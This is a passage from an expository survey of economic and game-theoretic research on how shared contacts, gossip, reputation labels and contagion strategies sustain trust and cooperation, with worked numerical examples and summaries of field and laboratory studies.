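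Later experiments give the case for access firmer support. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* reports on five years of trials that varied the number of weak ties among more than 20 million users of a professional networking site. Weaker ties led to more job moves, up to a point. When the researchers measured tie strength by the number of mutual connections, moderately weak ties led to the most moves.

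### Borrowing in two shantytowns

Karlan and colleagues tested their model on informal loans in two poor communities on the northern edge of Lima. In 2005, interviewers asked the heads of 299 households and their spouses to name up to ten people in the community with whom they spent the most time. Two people counted as linked if either named the other, and each person had 8.6 contacts on average. Respondents also said which of these contacts had lent them money in the past year. The 254 loans they reported averaged 76 soles, or about 23 dollars, which was less than a tenth of an average household's monthly income.

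People who need money borrow more, whatever their network looks like, so Karlan and colleagues compared each borrower's contacts only with one another, to see which of them the borrower had borrowed from. (Economists call this method borrower fixed effects.) They measured the strength of a link by how much time the two people spent together, and divided links into weak, medium and strong thirds. They gave a route through a shared contact the strength of its weaker link.

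In one simple table, 42 percent of loans were between people whose direct link and whose routes through shared contacts were both stronger than the borrower's average, while 14.5 percent were between people for whom both were weaker. These shares are not adjusted for the number of pairs in each group. If 42 percent of all pairs were in the first group, loans would be no more common in that group than among pairs overall.

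The main estimates don't have this problem. One more strong link or route to a contact multiplied the odds of borrowing from that person by 2.7, and a medium one multiplied them by 1.44. Weak ones had no clear effect. With one more strong link or route, a contact's chance of being the lender would rise from 10 percent to about 23 percent.

Both direct links and shared contacts seemed to help. When Karlan and colleagues estimated the two separately, their coefficients implied that a strong direct link multiplied the odds by about 3.7 and a strong route through a shared contact by about 2.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was so imprecise that a shared contact could be worth as much as a direct link or much less.

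The weakest-link test matters most for the theory because it helps distinguish collateral from other explanations. A lender might also favour people who share his friends because he cares about them or knows more about them. Karlan and colleagues argue that if Anna cares about Clara and Clara cares about Boris, Anna's concern for Boris should depend on a geometric average of the two links, and that if friends matter because they carry information, the ordinary average should matter instead. For links worth 1 and 4, the weakest-link rule gives 1, the geometric average 2 and the ordinary average 2.5.

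They therefore checked whether routes with one stronger link increased borrowing more than their weaker link implied. They found no significant extra effect and called this strong evidence for their rule, but the test can't distinguish their rule from one based on the ordinary average. On their estimates, if the average rule were right, a route with one medium and one strong link should add about 0.32 more to the log odds than a medium route does. The estimated extra was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.27, which gives a 95 percent range from about −0.46 to 0.60. Both zero and 0.32 are well inside that range.

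Karlan and colleagues admit that they cannot completely rule out altruism and information as explanations without better data. They also warn that borrowing may lead people to spend more time together, in which case the loans would explain the links. The study is also hard to apply to one-shot encounters, because every possible lender in the analysis was already one of the borrower's direct contacts. It shows whom people borrow from among those they know, but it doesn't show that two strangers will trust each other because they have friends in common.

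Random assignment can address reverse causality. Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy (2018), in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*, assigned partners at random in high-stakes games across 34 Indian villages. Socially close pairs cooperated even when nobody enforced their agreements, but distant pairs did not. Closeness could still promote cooperation through affection as well as collateral. Separating the two requires changing who bears the loss, as a later experiment with Peruvian borrowers and their cosigners did.

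### Does default cost a friendship?

The argument depends on the fourth stage, in which a broken promise ends a friendship. Clara has a more direct motive to punish Boris here than under the information argument, because he has broken a promise to her as well as to Anna. But she might still prefer to forgive him.

Karlan and colleagues offer a reason why Clara would stop seeing Boris if he didn't pay. Suppose that friendships sometimes end without an open break, and that each person knows when they have stopped valuing the other. Someone who still values a friend will pay what he promised. If Boris doesn't pay, Clara concludes that he has already stopped valuing her, and seeing him would then be unpleasant for both. She stays away because of what she has learned, and this gives Boris a reason to pay even if nobody expects any further dealings. Karlan and colleagues add that people may also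 end a friendship out of anger.

*Social Connections and Group Banking* (Karlan, 2007) provides some evidence on what happens to friendships after a default. It studied a Peruvian organisation that lent to groups of about 30 women. If one woman defaulted, the other members' savings covered her loan. Karlan asked members of 28 groups about women who had recently left. They said their friendship with the woman had weakened in 12.0 percent of cases where they believed she had left in default, and in 2.8 percent of the other cases.

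That comparison overstates the gap. The 2.8 percent is 245 out of 8,862 relationships, but in 5,264 of those the respondent didn't recognise the woman's name. Among women the respondents remembered, the figure is 6.8 percent. Default is still associated with more damaged friendships. In the model, default would have ended all of these friendships, but 88 percent survived it unchanged, even though the respondents' own savings had been at risk.

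Part of the explanation is that members could tell misfortune from cheating. For 38 of the 44 women who defaulted but stayed in their groups, at least one other member mentioned a setback the woman had suffered or said she had explained herself to the group. This fits the idea that friends treat default as a signal that someone no longer cares about them, since defaulting because of illness doesn't send that signal. It also means that friendship is better security against cheating than against misfortune.

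The closest relationships may not be the best security. *Social Collateral* (Diep-Nguyen and Dang, 2020) reports a randomised trial with credit-card customers of a Vietnamese bank who had agreed that the bank could tell one of their personal references if they fell behind. Customers who learned that the bank would really do so were late about a fifth less often than those who learned that it would not. The effect was clear when the reference was a friend or co-worker, but not significant when it was a relative. None of the references had promised to pay anything, so the trial measured the effect of possible exposure, not of losing a guarantor. The result suggests that how much a person values a relationship can differ from how much they could lose from it. A brother may matter more to Boris than any friend and still be useless as collateral if Boris knows that his brother will forgive him.

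## The case that closed groups make punishment credible

If Clara stops trading with Boris because he cheated Anna, she and Boris both lose. With the payoffs of the jewel deal and δ = 0.8, a permanent break reduces each one's payoff by (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Boris can therefore propose that they carry on as before, which would leave them both better off. If he expects Clara to agree, he has no reason to fear that she will punish him for cheating Anna.

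Under the information argument, Clara leaves because she expects Boris to cheat her next. But an expectation of honest trade would be just as stable and would leave them both better off. Two people who can talk may well agree to trade honestly.

*Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) illustrates the problem with the example of a firm that cannot commit to paying its two workers. Both workers threaten to quit if the firm fails to pay either of them, which should deter it more than the threat of losing one. But after cheating one worker, the firm can privately offer to continue with the other. If that worker accepts, the firm loses only the one it cheated.

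Game theorists call an arrangement renegotiation-proof if the players would never all prefer, even after someone has cheated, to switch to another arrangement that they could also sustain without outside help. The trigger strategy is not renegotiation-proof, because after a defection Clara and Boris would both prefer to start again.

### Friendships that cannot survive alone

Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, looked for networks in which forgiving a cheater would not work. In their model, people do each other favours, but any two people need favours from each other too rarely for their friendship alone to keep them helping.

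Suppose the giver of a favour loses 6 and the receiver gains 10, and each of two friends has a 10 percent chance per period of needing a favour from the other. Each then gains 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.4 per period on average from the friendship. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, its future value is 0.4 × 0.9/0.1 = 3.6. This is less than the 6 a giver would lose today, so two people with no other friends will refuse each other, though both would gain if both always helped.

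Now suppose Anna, Boris and Clara are all friends, and Anna asks Boris for a favour. If he refuses, their friendship ends and he has only Clara left. One friendship isn't enough to make him do favours, so he would refuse Clara too. Clara can see this, so she stops helping him. Anna and Clara now have only each other, so their friendship fails for the same reason. By refusing Anna, Boris would save 6 but lose two friendships worth a total of 7.2, so he does the favour.

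Clara makes no sacrifice here, because although she would gladly forgive Boris, she could not believe any promise he made her. The result depends on the assumption that a broken friendship stays broken. If the three could make up, they would all gain by doing so, and Boris would have no punishment to fear.

Stronger friendships can weaken the threat of punishment. Suppose the chance of needing a favour is 20 percent, so that each friendship is worth 7.2, and Anna asks for an exceptional favour that would leave Boris 10 worse off. If he refuses, he loses Anna, but Clara has no reason to leave. She can still rely on him for ordinary favours, because her friendship is worth more to him than the 6 he gives up by doing one. Boris therefore refuses, since he would lose only 7.2, which is less than 10, and not the 14.4 that both friendships are worth.

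A ring of four people also passes the test. If Boris, Anna, Eva and Clara form a ring in that order, each has two friends, but no two friends have a third in common. If Boris refuses Anna, each of them has one friend left and becomes unreliable, and the other friendships then end in turn until none remain. This deters Boris as effectively as the triangle did, so *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) counts rings of more than three people as renegotiation-proof. But Eva, who isn't Boris's friend, loses both her friendships because he refused Anna. Jackson and colleagues therefore also require enforcement to be local, so that a breach harms only the person responsible and that person's own friends.

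They prove that networks meeting both requirements contain only "supported" links, meaning that any two people who exchange favours have at least one friend in common. If everyone faces the same costs and benefits, these networks are "social quilts", made up of small groups whose members all know each other, joined like the branches of a tree. In the example the groups are triangles, because it takes two friendships to outweigh the cost of a favour. Clara might belong to one triangle with Anna and Boris and another with David and Felix. If Boris failed Anna, the first triangle would fall apart, but the second would survive because each of its members would still have two friends in it.

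Support depends on whether a shared friend exists, whereas in the information and collateral arguments the number or strength of shared contacts matters too. One shared friend is enough in the triangle, but more demanding favours would require larger groups. A group can also be too large. If David joined the triangle and became friends with everyone in it, Boris could refuse Anna and still have two friends, which might be enough for them to keep trusting him. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (2017) measures a person's "favor capital" by counting the friends with whom the person has another friend in common. Someone at the centre of a large star has no favor capital, because their friends don't know each other.

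The argument is harder to apply to two people who will deal only once. Cooperation in the triangle breaks down because Boris, having lost Anna, has too little left to lose. If Anna was never going to deal with him again, cheating her leaves his other relationships unchanged, so anyone who could trust him before still can.

### Punishment that pays the punisher

Ali and colleagues solve the problem of forgiveness differently, by letting the punisher benefit. They use penance, an idea from the economist Eric van Damme. In their model, everyone deals with everyone else repeatedly, and everyone sees what happens. A person who cheats must do a favour for the next partner they meet and get nothing in return. Everyone else carries on as usual, and the cheater does too after the penance. The partner who receives the favour is better off than if nothing had happened, so they don't want to renegotiate.

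Penance could also protect Anna's single deal. Suppose that Clara and Boris regularly play the jewel-deal prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.8, and she hears that he has cheated Anna. At their next meeting he sends good stones and she doesn't pay, so she gets 5 instead of 3 and he gets 0 instead of 3. When he cheats Anna, that future loss is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to him, more than the 2 he gains. He will accept the penance because getting 0 now and trading honestly afterwards is worth 12 in total, while putting it off for one round is worth 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.6. Clara would lose 2 by forgiving him. One shared contact is enough, whether or not she knows any of his other customers.

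Ali and colleagues prove that the chance to renegotiate does not reduce cooperation at all when everyone can see everything. If people see only their own dealings, secret agreements between pairs do some harm, but the share of the gains lost approaches zero as the community grows. Renegotiation again causes no loss when one principal deals with many agents who can talk to each other, the case most like Boris and his customers. Ali and colleagues say earlier studies found renegotiation more damaging partly because those studies assumed that both sides of a relationship would behave alike after a breach.

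Closed groups are therefore not the only way to keep forgiveness from weakening punishment. But penance requires people to know what the cheater owes and whether he has provided it. If Clara and David never talk, each might demand free stones for the same fraud.

### Favours in Indian villages

Jackson and colleagues looked for supported links in survey data from 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The *README File* for their data lists the exact questions. Interviewers asked villagers whom they would go to for kerosene or rice, a loan of 50 rupees for a day, advice on a difficult personal decision, or help getting to a hospital. Fifty rupees was about a dollar, in an area where people earned around three dollars a day or less. Most of these questions were hypothetical, so the answers reflect the help people expected more than the help they received. The survey also asked about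 social ties, such as whose house people visited in their free time.

The villages had high support and low clustering, as one would expect in a quilt. Someone who belongs to four triangles has eight friends and shares a friend with each of them, so all of that person's links are supported. But only four of the 28 possible pairs among those eight friends know each other, so the person's clustering coefficient is 14 percent. Support in the villages may have been higher than measured, because Jackson and colleagues left out people who had not been interviewed, some of whom may have been shared friends.

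Chance alone would produce a gap between support and clustering, however. In a village of 200 people who each have about eight random friends, about 4 percent of the pairs among a person's friends would know each other, but about 27 percent of linked pairs would have a friend in common, because any of the other 198 people could be that friend. Jackson and colleagues therefore also compared support with a random benchmark, which they estimated separately for each village, allowing for the distance between houses. Even support well above this benchmark could have other causes. Relatives, for example, know many of the same people and may help each other out of affection.

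Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2021), in *The Local Approach to Causal Inference under Network Interference*, used the same data to test whether support is all that matters. They used social ties to indicate who could monitor whom, and compared the number of physical favours done by people in different network positions.

In the simplest position, a person has one friend, who has one other friend. In the next, that friend has two other friends. The person then shares a contact with two people instead of one, but clustering remains zero. Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan found no sign that this affected favours, with estimated differences ranging from −0.05 to 0.06. In the third position, the person is also friends with one of those two people, which completes a triangle. The estimates were then 0.3 to 0.55 favours higher, with a p-value of 0.078. They concluded that clustering may matter after all.

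The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The p-value of 0.078 is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and clustering may not explain the difference between the second and third positions. The person in the third position has two friends instead of one, and someone with more friends may do more favours whether or not those friends know each other.

### When one customer has not heard

Closure can also matter because punishing one fraud may leave other people unprotected. Balmaceda and Escobar (2014), in *Trust in Cohesive Communities*, study a single trustee who deals with many investors. In each round, one randomly selected investor decides how much to entrust to him. If he cheats, only the victim and the victim's direct contacts find out.

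Suppose Boris is the trustee and his customers are Clara, David and Eva. He earns 1 from each honest deal, and by cheating he can also keep whatever the customer entrusted to him. With δ = 0.75, each customer's future business is worth (0.75/0.25) × 1/3 = 1 to him. If all three customers know each other, he loses all three by cheating any one of them, so each can safely entrust 3.

Now suppose that Clara and Eva don't know each other, though David knows both. If Boris cheats Clara, he loses her business and David's, worth 2 together, and Eva is in the same position. Yet Clara and Eva can't each safely entrust 2, because once Boris has cheated Clara and lost David, only Eva's own business, worth 1, gives him a reason to be honest with her. She has heard nothing and still entrusts 2, so he cheats her too when her turn comes. The two frauds together leave him 0.5 better off than honesty would.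 If everyone who hears of a fraud leaves for good, and Clara and Eva entrust equal amounts, the most that each can safely entrust is about 1.67.

David can leave only once. His departure punishes the fraud against Clara, but it also removes part of the threat that protected Eva.

Balmaceda and Escobar prove that closed groups of equal size avoid this loss. Suppose that Boris has six customers with two contacts each, who form either a ring or two separate triangles. He would lose three customers after a first fraud in either case. In the triangles, the other three would still protect each other fully. In the ring, two of the remaining three would each have lost a contact, so Boris would lose fewer customers by cheating one of them. Boris and all his customers do at least as well in the triangles as in any equilibrium of the ring, and some do better.

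The ranking reverses if news immediately reaches everyone connected by any chain of contacts. In two triangles, which have six links, news of each fraud reaches only three people. In a line of six people, which has five links, it reaches everyone. Balmaceda and Escobar use this to reconcile Coleman with Burt, since closure is better when news stops at the victim's contacts and loose networks are better when it travels the whole chain. Karlan and colleagues' reconciliation depended instead on the value of what people exchange.

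It can also be better to distribute links unevenly. Under some payoffs, a star network, in which one investor knows all the others, gives the greatest total benefit, even though it is the opposite of a closed group.

These results show how closed groups make a punishment more effective if people carry it out, but they do not deal with forgiveness. Boris and David would both gain by continuing to trade after the fraud against Clara, and Balmaceda and Escobar's equilibria do not have to be renegotiation-proof.

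### News that spreads through conduct

In *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, Ali and Miller (2013) assume that people see only their own dealings. Suppose that Anna, Boris and Clara are regular partners who meet in pairs at random times. If Boris cheats Anna, she cheats Clara the next time they meet, and Clara then stops cooperating with both of them. Boris can gain from cheating again only if he meets Clara before Anna does.

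The partners also choose the stakes of each deal. At stake x, each partner gets x if both are honest, and a partner who cheats an honest one gets x + x², so the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of honesty. If each pair's future meetings are worth ten times as much as one meeting today, Ali and Miller's formulas give the following limits.

| Network and information | Highest stake at which honesty pays |
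|---|---|
| Two people relying only on each other | 10.0 |
| Ring of six, news spreads through conduct | 10.3 |
| Ring of four, news spreads through conduct | 11.3 |
| Triangle, news spreads through conduct | 13.2 |
| Triangle, everyone sees everything at once | 20.0 |

Everyone in the rings and triangles has two partners, so the differences among the three middle rows come only from how far the news has to travel. In a ring of six, Boris will probably reach his other partner before the news does. If the network has no rings, news of his cheating never gets back to his other partners, and the limit stays at 10. In a triangle, a shared partner who learns everything at once doubles the limit. If news spreads only through conduct, the shared partner has to find out by being cheated, and the limit rises by only about a third.

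Ali and Miller prove a general version of this result. If nobody can have more than a certain number of partners, people do best on average in separate cliques, groups in which everybody is everybody else's partner. This holds however patient people are and however often they meet, as long as they keep to the same terms while nobody cheats. The theorem does not show that people will form such cliques. Clustering would be 100 percent in separate cliques, so the low clustering in the Indian villages suggests that people there had not formed them.

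The process is also hard to accept as a description of how people behave. After being cheated, Anna cheats Clara, who did nothing wrong. Ali and colleagues themselves consider it more natural for innocent people to keep cooperating with each other and shun the cheater. Anna could tell Clara what happened, but Clara would have to decide whether to believe her.

### Fixed links and full knowledge

Ali and Miller assume that everyone knows the whole network and that it never changes. The favours example depends on both assumptions too. Clara stops doing favours for Boris because she knows that, without Anna, they have no friend in common who would give him a reason to help her. If she wrongly believed that David was friends with both of them, she might continue, and Boris would lose less by refusing Anna. Such mistakes are likely, since surveys have found that even in workplaces with a few dozen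 people, employees' accounts of who is connected to whom are less than half accurate.

If links can change, Boris may be able to replace Anna. Suppose he soon makes friends with someone else who knows Clara. He again has two friendships worth 7.2 in total, which is enough to make him do favours costing 6. Clara can rely on him as before, so he has lost almost nothing by refusing Anna.

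## The case that cooperation does not need shared contacts

Boris may have a reason to be honest with Anna even if they share no contacts. If he cheats her, she may cheat others, who may cheat others in turn until someone cheats him, as in Ali and Miller's networks. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation this way even when its members know only their own experience.

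In random matching, an even number of people, N, split into pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Every pairing is equally likely, whatever happened before. The players cannot recognise earlier partners, talk to each other or see anyone else's games. In a population of 1,000, any two people meet once every 999 periods on average, so almost every game is a one-shot encounter, and the players have no network, open or closed.

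Everyone follows a contagion strategy. They cooperate until they take part in a deal in which someone defects, and from then on they defect against everybody.

### How one fraud spreads

Suppose six traders, including Anna and Boris, meet in this way every day and face the payoffs of the jewel deal. On day 1 Boris cheats Anna, while the other four trade honestly. On day 2 both Boris and Anna defect. With probability 1/5 they meet each other and nobody else is affected. Otherwise each of them cheats an honest trader, and four people defect on day 3. The last two honest traders then avoid being cheated only if they meet each other, which again has probability 1/5. The table averages over all possible pairings.

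| Day | People defecting | Chance that Boris meets an honest partner | Boris's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 80% | 4.20 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 48% | 2.92 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 16% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4% | 1.18 |

He would have earned 3 every day by being honest, so cheating leaves him better off for two days and worse off from the third. Nobody has to identify him, because the people who cheat him would cheat anyone.

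With these payoffs, honesty is the better choice if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.74. If the six could recognise each other but relied only on their own memories, the threshold would be 0.83, by the earlier formula for atomized groups. In a population of 1,000, the thresholds are about 0.93 with contagion and 0.999 with personal memory. Contagion does better in large populations because it spreads fast. Camera and Gioffré (2014) point out in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that the number of defectors can double in each period. It can therefore reach 1,000 in ten periods and a million in twenty.

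### Will the victim cheat the next person?

The calculation assumes that Anna will cheat an innocent stranger on day 2, but *Lecture 16* (Pei 2023) explains why she may prefer not to. She believes that only she and Boris have been affected so far. Cooperating for a while can slow the breakdown and let her meet more honest partners.

With the payoffs of the jewel deal, she would still cheat because the temptation is so large. But suppose cheating an honest partner brings only 3.5 instead of 5, and δ is 0.9. Cooperating on day 2 lowers her payoff that day by 0.5 if she meets an honest trader and by 1 if she meets Boris, or by 0.6 on average. If she meets an honest trader, that person stays honest, and three people defect on day 3 instead of four. This gains her 0.68 on average, which is more than she loses. She therefore cooperates, so the threat meant to deter Boris is not credible.

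Kandori's solution was to assume that a player loses a lot by cooperating with a defector. For any temptation and any population size, contagion is an equilibrium if this loss, P − S, is large enough and the players are patient enough. In the example, the loss would have to be about 1.4 instead of 1. Camera and Gioffré calculated a loss that is always large enough, (N − 2)(R − P). It is 8 for six traders and 1,996 for 1,000 traders, although a smaller loss is often enough.

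Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) removed this condition by adding amnesties. Suppose everyone sees the same random draw each morning, and on one day in five the draw means they should forget the past and cooperate. Anna now gains less by slowing the breakdown, because an amnesty may soon end it anyway. Her benefit from cooperating on day 2 falls from 0.68 to 0.48, which is less than the 0.6 she gives up by cooperating, so she cheats. The punishment is still long enough to deter Boris.

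In general, Ellison made amnesties just frequent enough that an honest player is indifferent between cooperating and committing the first fraud. An extra defector harms a player's prospects less when others are already defecting, so a player who has seen a fraud prefers to defect. This works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs and any population size if δ is close enough to 1.

Very patient players don't need the random draw. They can treat odd and even days as separate games and punish a fraud committed on an odd day only on later odd days. In the example, this lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81, which is just enough to make Anna cheat.

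Amnesties also stop a single mistake from ending cooperation for good. Ellison showed that cooperation remains nearly complete if mistakes are rare and independent. Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that this result holds for a fixed population as mistakes become rarer, but not for a fixed error rate as the population grows. If 1 percent of actions go wrong, a population of 1,000 has about ten mistakes per period.

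Contagion also depends on both sides being able to cheat. In the trust game, Anna can respond to a fraud only by refusing to buy. After a single fraud in a market with hundreds of sellers, her next seller is almost certainly honest, so she keeps buying and no one else learns of the fraud.

Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz for large communities of very patient traders. In a long opening phase, buyers do nothing about fraud. In a shorter second phase, all sellers supply bad goods, and only buyers who have already been cheated refuse to buy. They lose nothing by refusing at that point, and they can believe that many others have been cheated too. If nobody cheated in the opening phase, honest trade then resumes for good. The scheme shows that cooperation is possible, but it is hard to imagine real traders agreeing on it.

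### A label in place of a friend

Kandori's second result requires more information but much simpler behaviour. Each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes according to a fixed rule. He proved that a community with suitable labels can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if its members are patient enough.

Suppose that traders wear white badges, and that a trader's badge turns red if they cheat someone with a white badge. When a trader with a white badge meets one with a red badge, the first defects and the second cooperates, and the red badge then turns white again. When two traders with red badges meet, both defect and both badges turn white.

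If Boris cheats Anna, he gains 2 today but gets 0 instead of 3 tomorrow. The loss deters him if 3δ is at least 2, which means δ must be at least 2/3. Once his badge is red, he could defect and get 1 instead of 0, but the badge would then stay red for another day and he would lose 3δ. His next partner gains by punishing him, getting 5 instead of 3.

This is the same penance as in the closure argument, but any stranger can collect it, not just Clara. The threshold is the same for six traders as for a million, but someone has to keep the badges accurate.

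Traders must also be unable to discard a bad label. Online sellers can often leave a site and return under a new name. Wolitzky describes a remedy analysed by Friedman and Resnick, in which newcomers always cooperate but established traders sometimes defect against them, so starting again is no escape. But honest newcomers are treated this way too, and if people sometimes make mistakes, the need for this treatment limits the community's payoffs however patient its members are.

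Ahn and Suominen (2001), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, relied on spectators instead of official labels. In their model, a seller who is tempted to supply low quality meets a randomly chosen buyer in each period. Other buyers see the deal only if they are that buyer's neighbours in that period, and they may then send signals to others. If there are enough buyers, the seller may supply high quality even though each buyer is very unlikely to see a given deal. For example, if 1,000 buyers each have a 1 percent chance of seeing a deal, ten see it on average, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000.

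The result is for a game in which only the seller can cheat, and it assumes that buyers can stay in touch for free. If they have to pay, there is always some chance of low quality, presumably because buyers would not pay for information about a seller who was certain to be honest.

### Why a refusal needs a reason

Biologists reached a similar idea by studying indirect reciprocity, in which a person who helps someone receives help from somebody else. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled a population in which randomly chosen people can give up some of their own payoff to help others. Each person has an image score that goes up when they help and down when they refuse. People who help only those with high enough scores can do well in the model, even if they never meet the same person twice.

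The condition can be derived in a simplified version. Suppose that helping costs 6 and is worth 10 to the recipient, as in the earlier example of favours. Everyone is a possible giver as often as a possible recipient, and givers refuse only people they know to be refusers. Over one turn in each role, a helper gains 10 − 6 = 4. If givers know a person's score with probability q, a refuser gets help only from givers who don't know their score, and so gains 10(1 − q) on average. Helping is better when 4 is more than 10(1 − q), which means q must be above 0.6, or in general above the ratio of cost to benefit.

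But image scores can discourage people from punishing. Suppose Boris has refused to help Anna and now needs help from Clara. If Clara refuses, her own score falls, and David may later refuse to help her. She saves 6 now but may lose 10 later, so she can be better off helping Boris despite his bad score. If instead she and everyone after her refuse, one bad act sets off a chain of refusals, much like contagion.

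The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids this. Under it, people lose their good standing only by refusing someone in good standing. Clara can then refuse Boris without losing her own. But David has to know that she refused Boris and whether Boris deserved it, which depends on how Boris treated Anna and on what Anna had done before. A list of past actions is therefore not enough unless it also records the circumstances. Observers also need to agree on who is in good standing, which is harder if they have heard different stories.

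*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) discusses a theorem by Heller and Mohlin about players who see some of their partner's past actions but not the reasons for them. If a few players are committed to defecting, cooperation is impossible whenever a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The jewel deal meets this condition because the gains are 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

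Wolitzky notes that biologists usually compare a few fixed strategies, whereas economists ask whether a player could do better with any other strategy. A strategy that beats the few it is compared with may still do worse than one that was left out. Only experiments can establish whether people follow strategies that pass either test.

### A few people who always cheat

Kandori's and Ellison's results assume that everyone is rational and follows the equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky instead gave each player a small, independent probability of being a "bad type" who always defects. If players are anonymous, then for any such probability, however small, and any level of patience, average payoffs in every equilibrium are close to those of universal defection once the population is large enough.

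Suppose each of 10,000 traders has a 1 percent chance of being a bad type. About 100 will be bad types, but the number could easily be 90 or 110. If Boris starts to behave like a bad type, he adds one to that number, which makes almost no difference to how other traders treat him. So neither he nor any other trader has a reason to give up the gains from cheating.

Recognising partners helps if the same people meet often, because each pair can then rely on its own threats. But if δ is 0.999, Boris cares about roughly the next 1,000 periods and meets any particular trader only about once in 10,000. The threat of losing one partner is too weak to deter him, so other people have to learn that he cheats. If they cannot talk, a player learns from each meeting only whether one partner cooperated. Keeping track of 10,000 people this way takes a number of periods proportional to the population, and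 by then the punishment is too distant to matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that average payoffs approach those of mutual defection as (1 − δ)N, which is 10 in this example, becomes very large.

Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before each deal. In the simpler of two schemes that Sugaya and Wolitzky analyse, everyone keeps a blacklist of cheaters, shares it with each new partner and defects only against people on it. Boris cannot stop the news of his cheating by keeping quiet, because the other traders pass it on. The news can reach all 10,000 traders in a small multiple of 14 periods, which is soon enough to deter him. Formally, (1 − δ) log N must be close to zero, and here it is about 0.01.

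People who talk learn who committed a fraud, so they can avoid Boris and keep trading with everyone else. This is the advantage of talking over contagion, which spreads news of a fraud just as quickly. As with standing, the blacklist must leave out people who defected only to punish, for example by listing only those who defected against a cooperator.

This scheme is only an approximate equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by departing from it. It fails in the unlikely event that a trader learns almost everyone is a bad type. She would then cheat the few honest people left, because she would hardly ever meet them again. Sugaya and Wolitzky also constructed an exact equilibrium, in which people keep cooperating only after learning through conversation that enough others are rational.

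Both results assume that bad types are selfish but not malicious, so they say whatever serves their interests and do not lie simply to do harm. Cooperation also requires a range of possible messages large enough to describe the individual reputations of a substantial share of the population. Gossip is essential in this model, but it passes between strangers who happen to meet, so Anna and Boris need no friends in common.

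### Noise and small stakes

Deals can also fail when both sides are honest. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) studied how much cooperation survives when this happens often. In their model, a deal succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. The population is large enough that chance averages out, and people leave at random and newcomers replace them. Partners are matched at random and see each other's complete record of successes and failures, but not who caused a failure.

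Fudenberg and Wolitzky considered only equilibria in which two partners never both defect when mutual cooperation would also be stable and better for both. Under this restriction, the best strategy for people with long enough lives is "tolerant contagion". Everyone starts out honest. After a failed deal, the community either overlooks the failure or treats it as a dispute, at random. Anyone with a dispute on their record defects forever, and honest people defect against them. Those deals fail too, so people who have done nothing wrong can end up with disputes on their records.

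The table applies their formulas to the jewel deal when one honest deal in nine fails. It shows average welfare as a percentage of the gains from full cooperation, for different payoffs from cheating. The middle column covers a community whose members can refuse to deal with someone without creating another failure.

| Payoff from cheating a cooperator | Random partners | Random partners who can refuse a deal | One permanent partner |
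|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| 3.6 | 89 | 93 | 96 |
| 3.9 | 75 | 89 | 94 |
| 5 (the original deal) | 0 | 77 | 88 |

When the gain from cheating is small, a community of strangers does almost as well as a permanent partnership. In the original jewel deal, the community cannot cooperate at all, because the punishment needed to deter cheating would also spread to too many innocent people. A permanent partner suffers only from failures in their own partnership.

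Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that wider communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings if trading with many people has some other advantage, such as specialisation. They assume that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as stakes rise, but know of no direct evidence for this. The result also depends on their restriction, because a community can sometimes do as well as a permanent partnership if two people with bad records defect against each other even when both would rather cooperate.

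### What can replace Clara

As a shared contact, Clara finds out what Boris did and punishes him if he cheated. An accurate public record can tell everyone what he did, so where one exists, adding more shared contacts should make little difference to his honesty. Strangers can also spread this information if they talk freely and know whom they are talking about. The whole population can take over the punishment without any record, but in a large population a small share of habitual cheaters is enough to make the threat useless. None of these substitutes can deter a seller who is about to retire, and neither can the loss of shared customers.

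## Does knowing how someone treated others raise cooperation?

In laboratory experiments, researchers can show each player what the others have done, so players get accurate information immediately and without having to gossip. If knowing how a person treated third parties is enough to raise cooperation, it should do so under these conditions.

### Groups of six, with and without the news

Corten and colleagues used this approach to test Raub and Weesie's model with 156 people in 26 groups of six at Stanford and Berkeley. Nearly all were undergraduates. In each of 40 rounds, everyone had two random partners, as in the earlier example, and chose separately how to treat each one. Players earned 60 points for defecting against a cooperator, 40 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection and none for cooperating with a defector. These payoffs give the same thresholds as the jewel deal, 1/2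 with full information and 5/7 without it.

People in half the groups saw only the results of their own games, while those in the other half saw the results of every game in their group. The researchers left out the last five rounds, when people often stop cooperating because the end is near. They also treated each group as one observation, since its members influence each other. The table compares the fully informed groups with the others. Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the extra information had no effect.

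| | Cooperation in rounds 1–35 | Cooperation when two people first met |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 14 groups | Lower (p = 0.28) | Lower (p = 0.22) |
| Berkeley, 12 groups | Higher (p = 0.20) | Lower (p = 0.62) |
| Both together | Almost the same (p = 0.82) | Lower (p = 0.40) |

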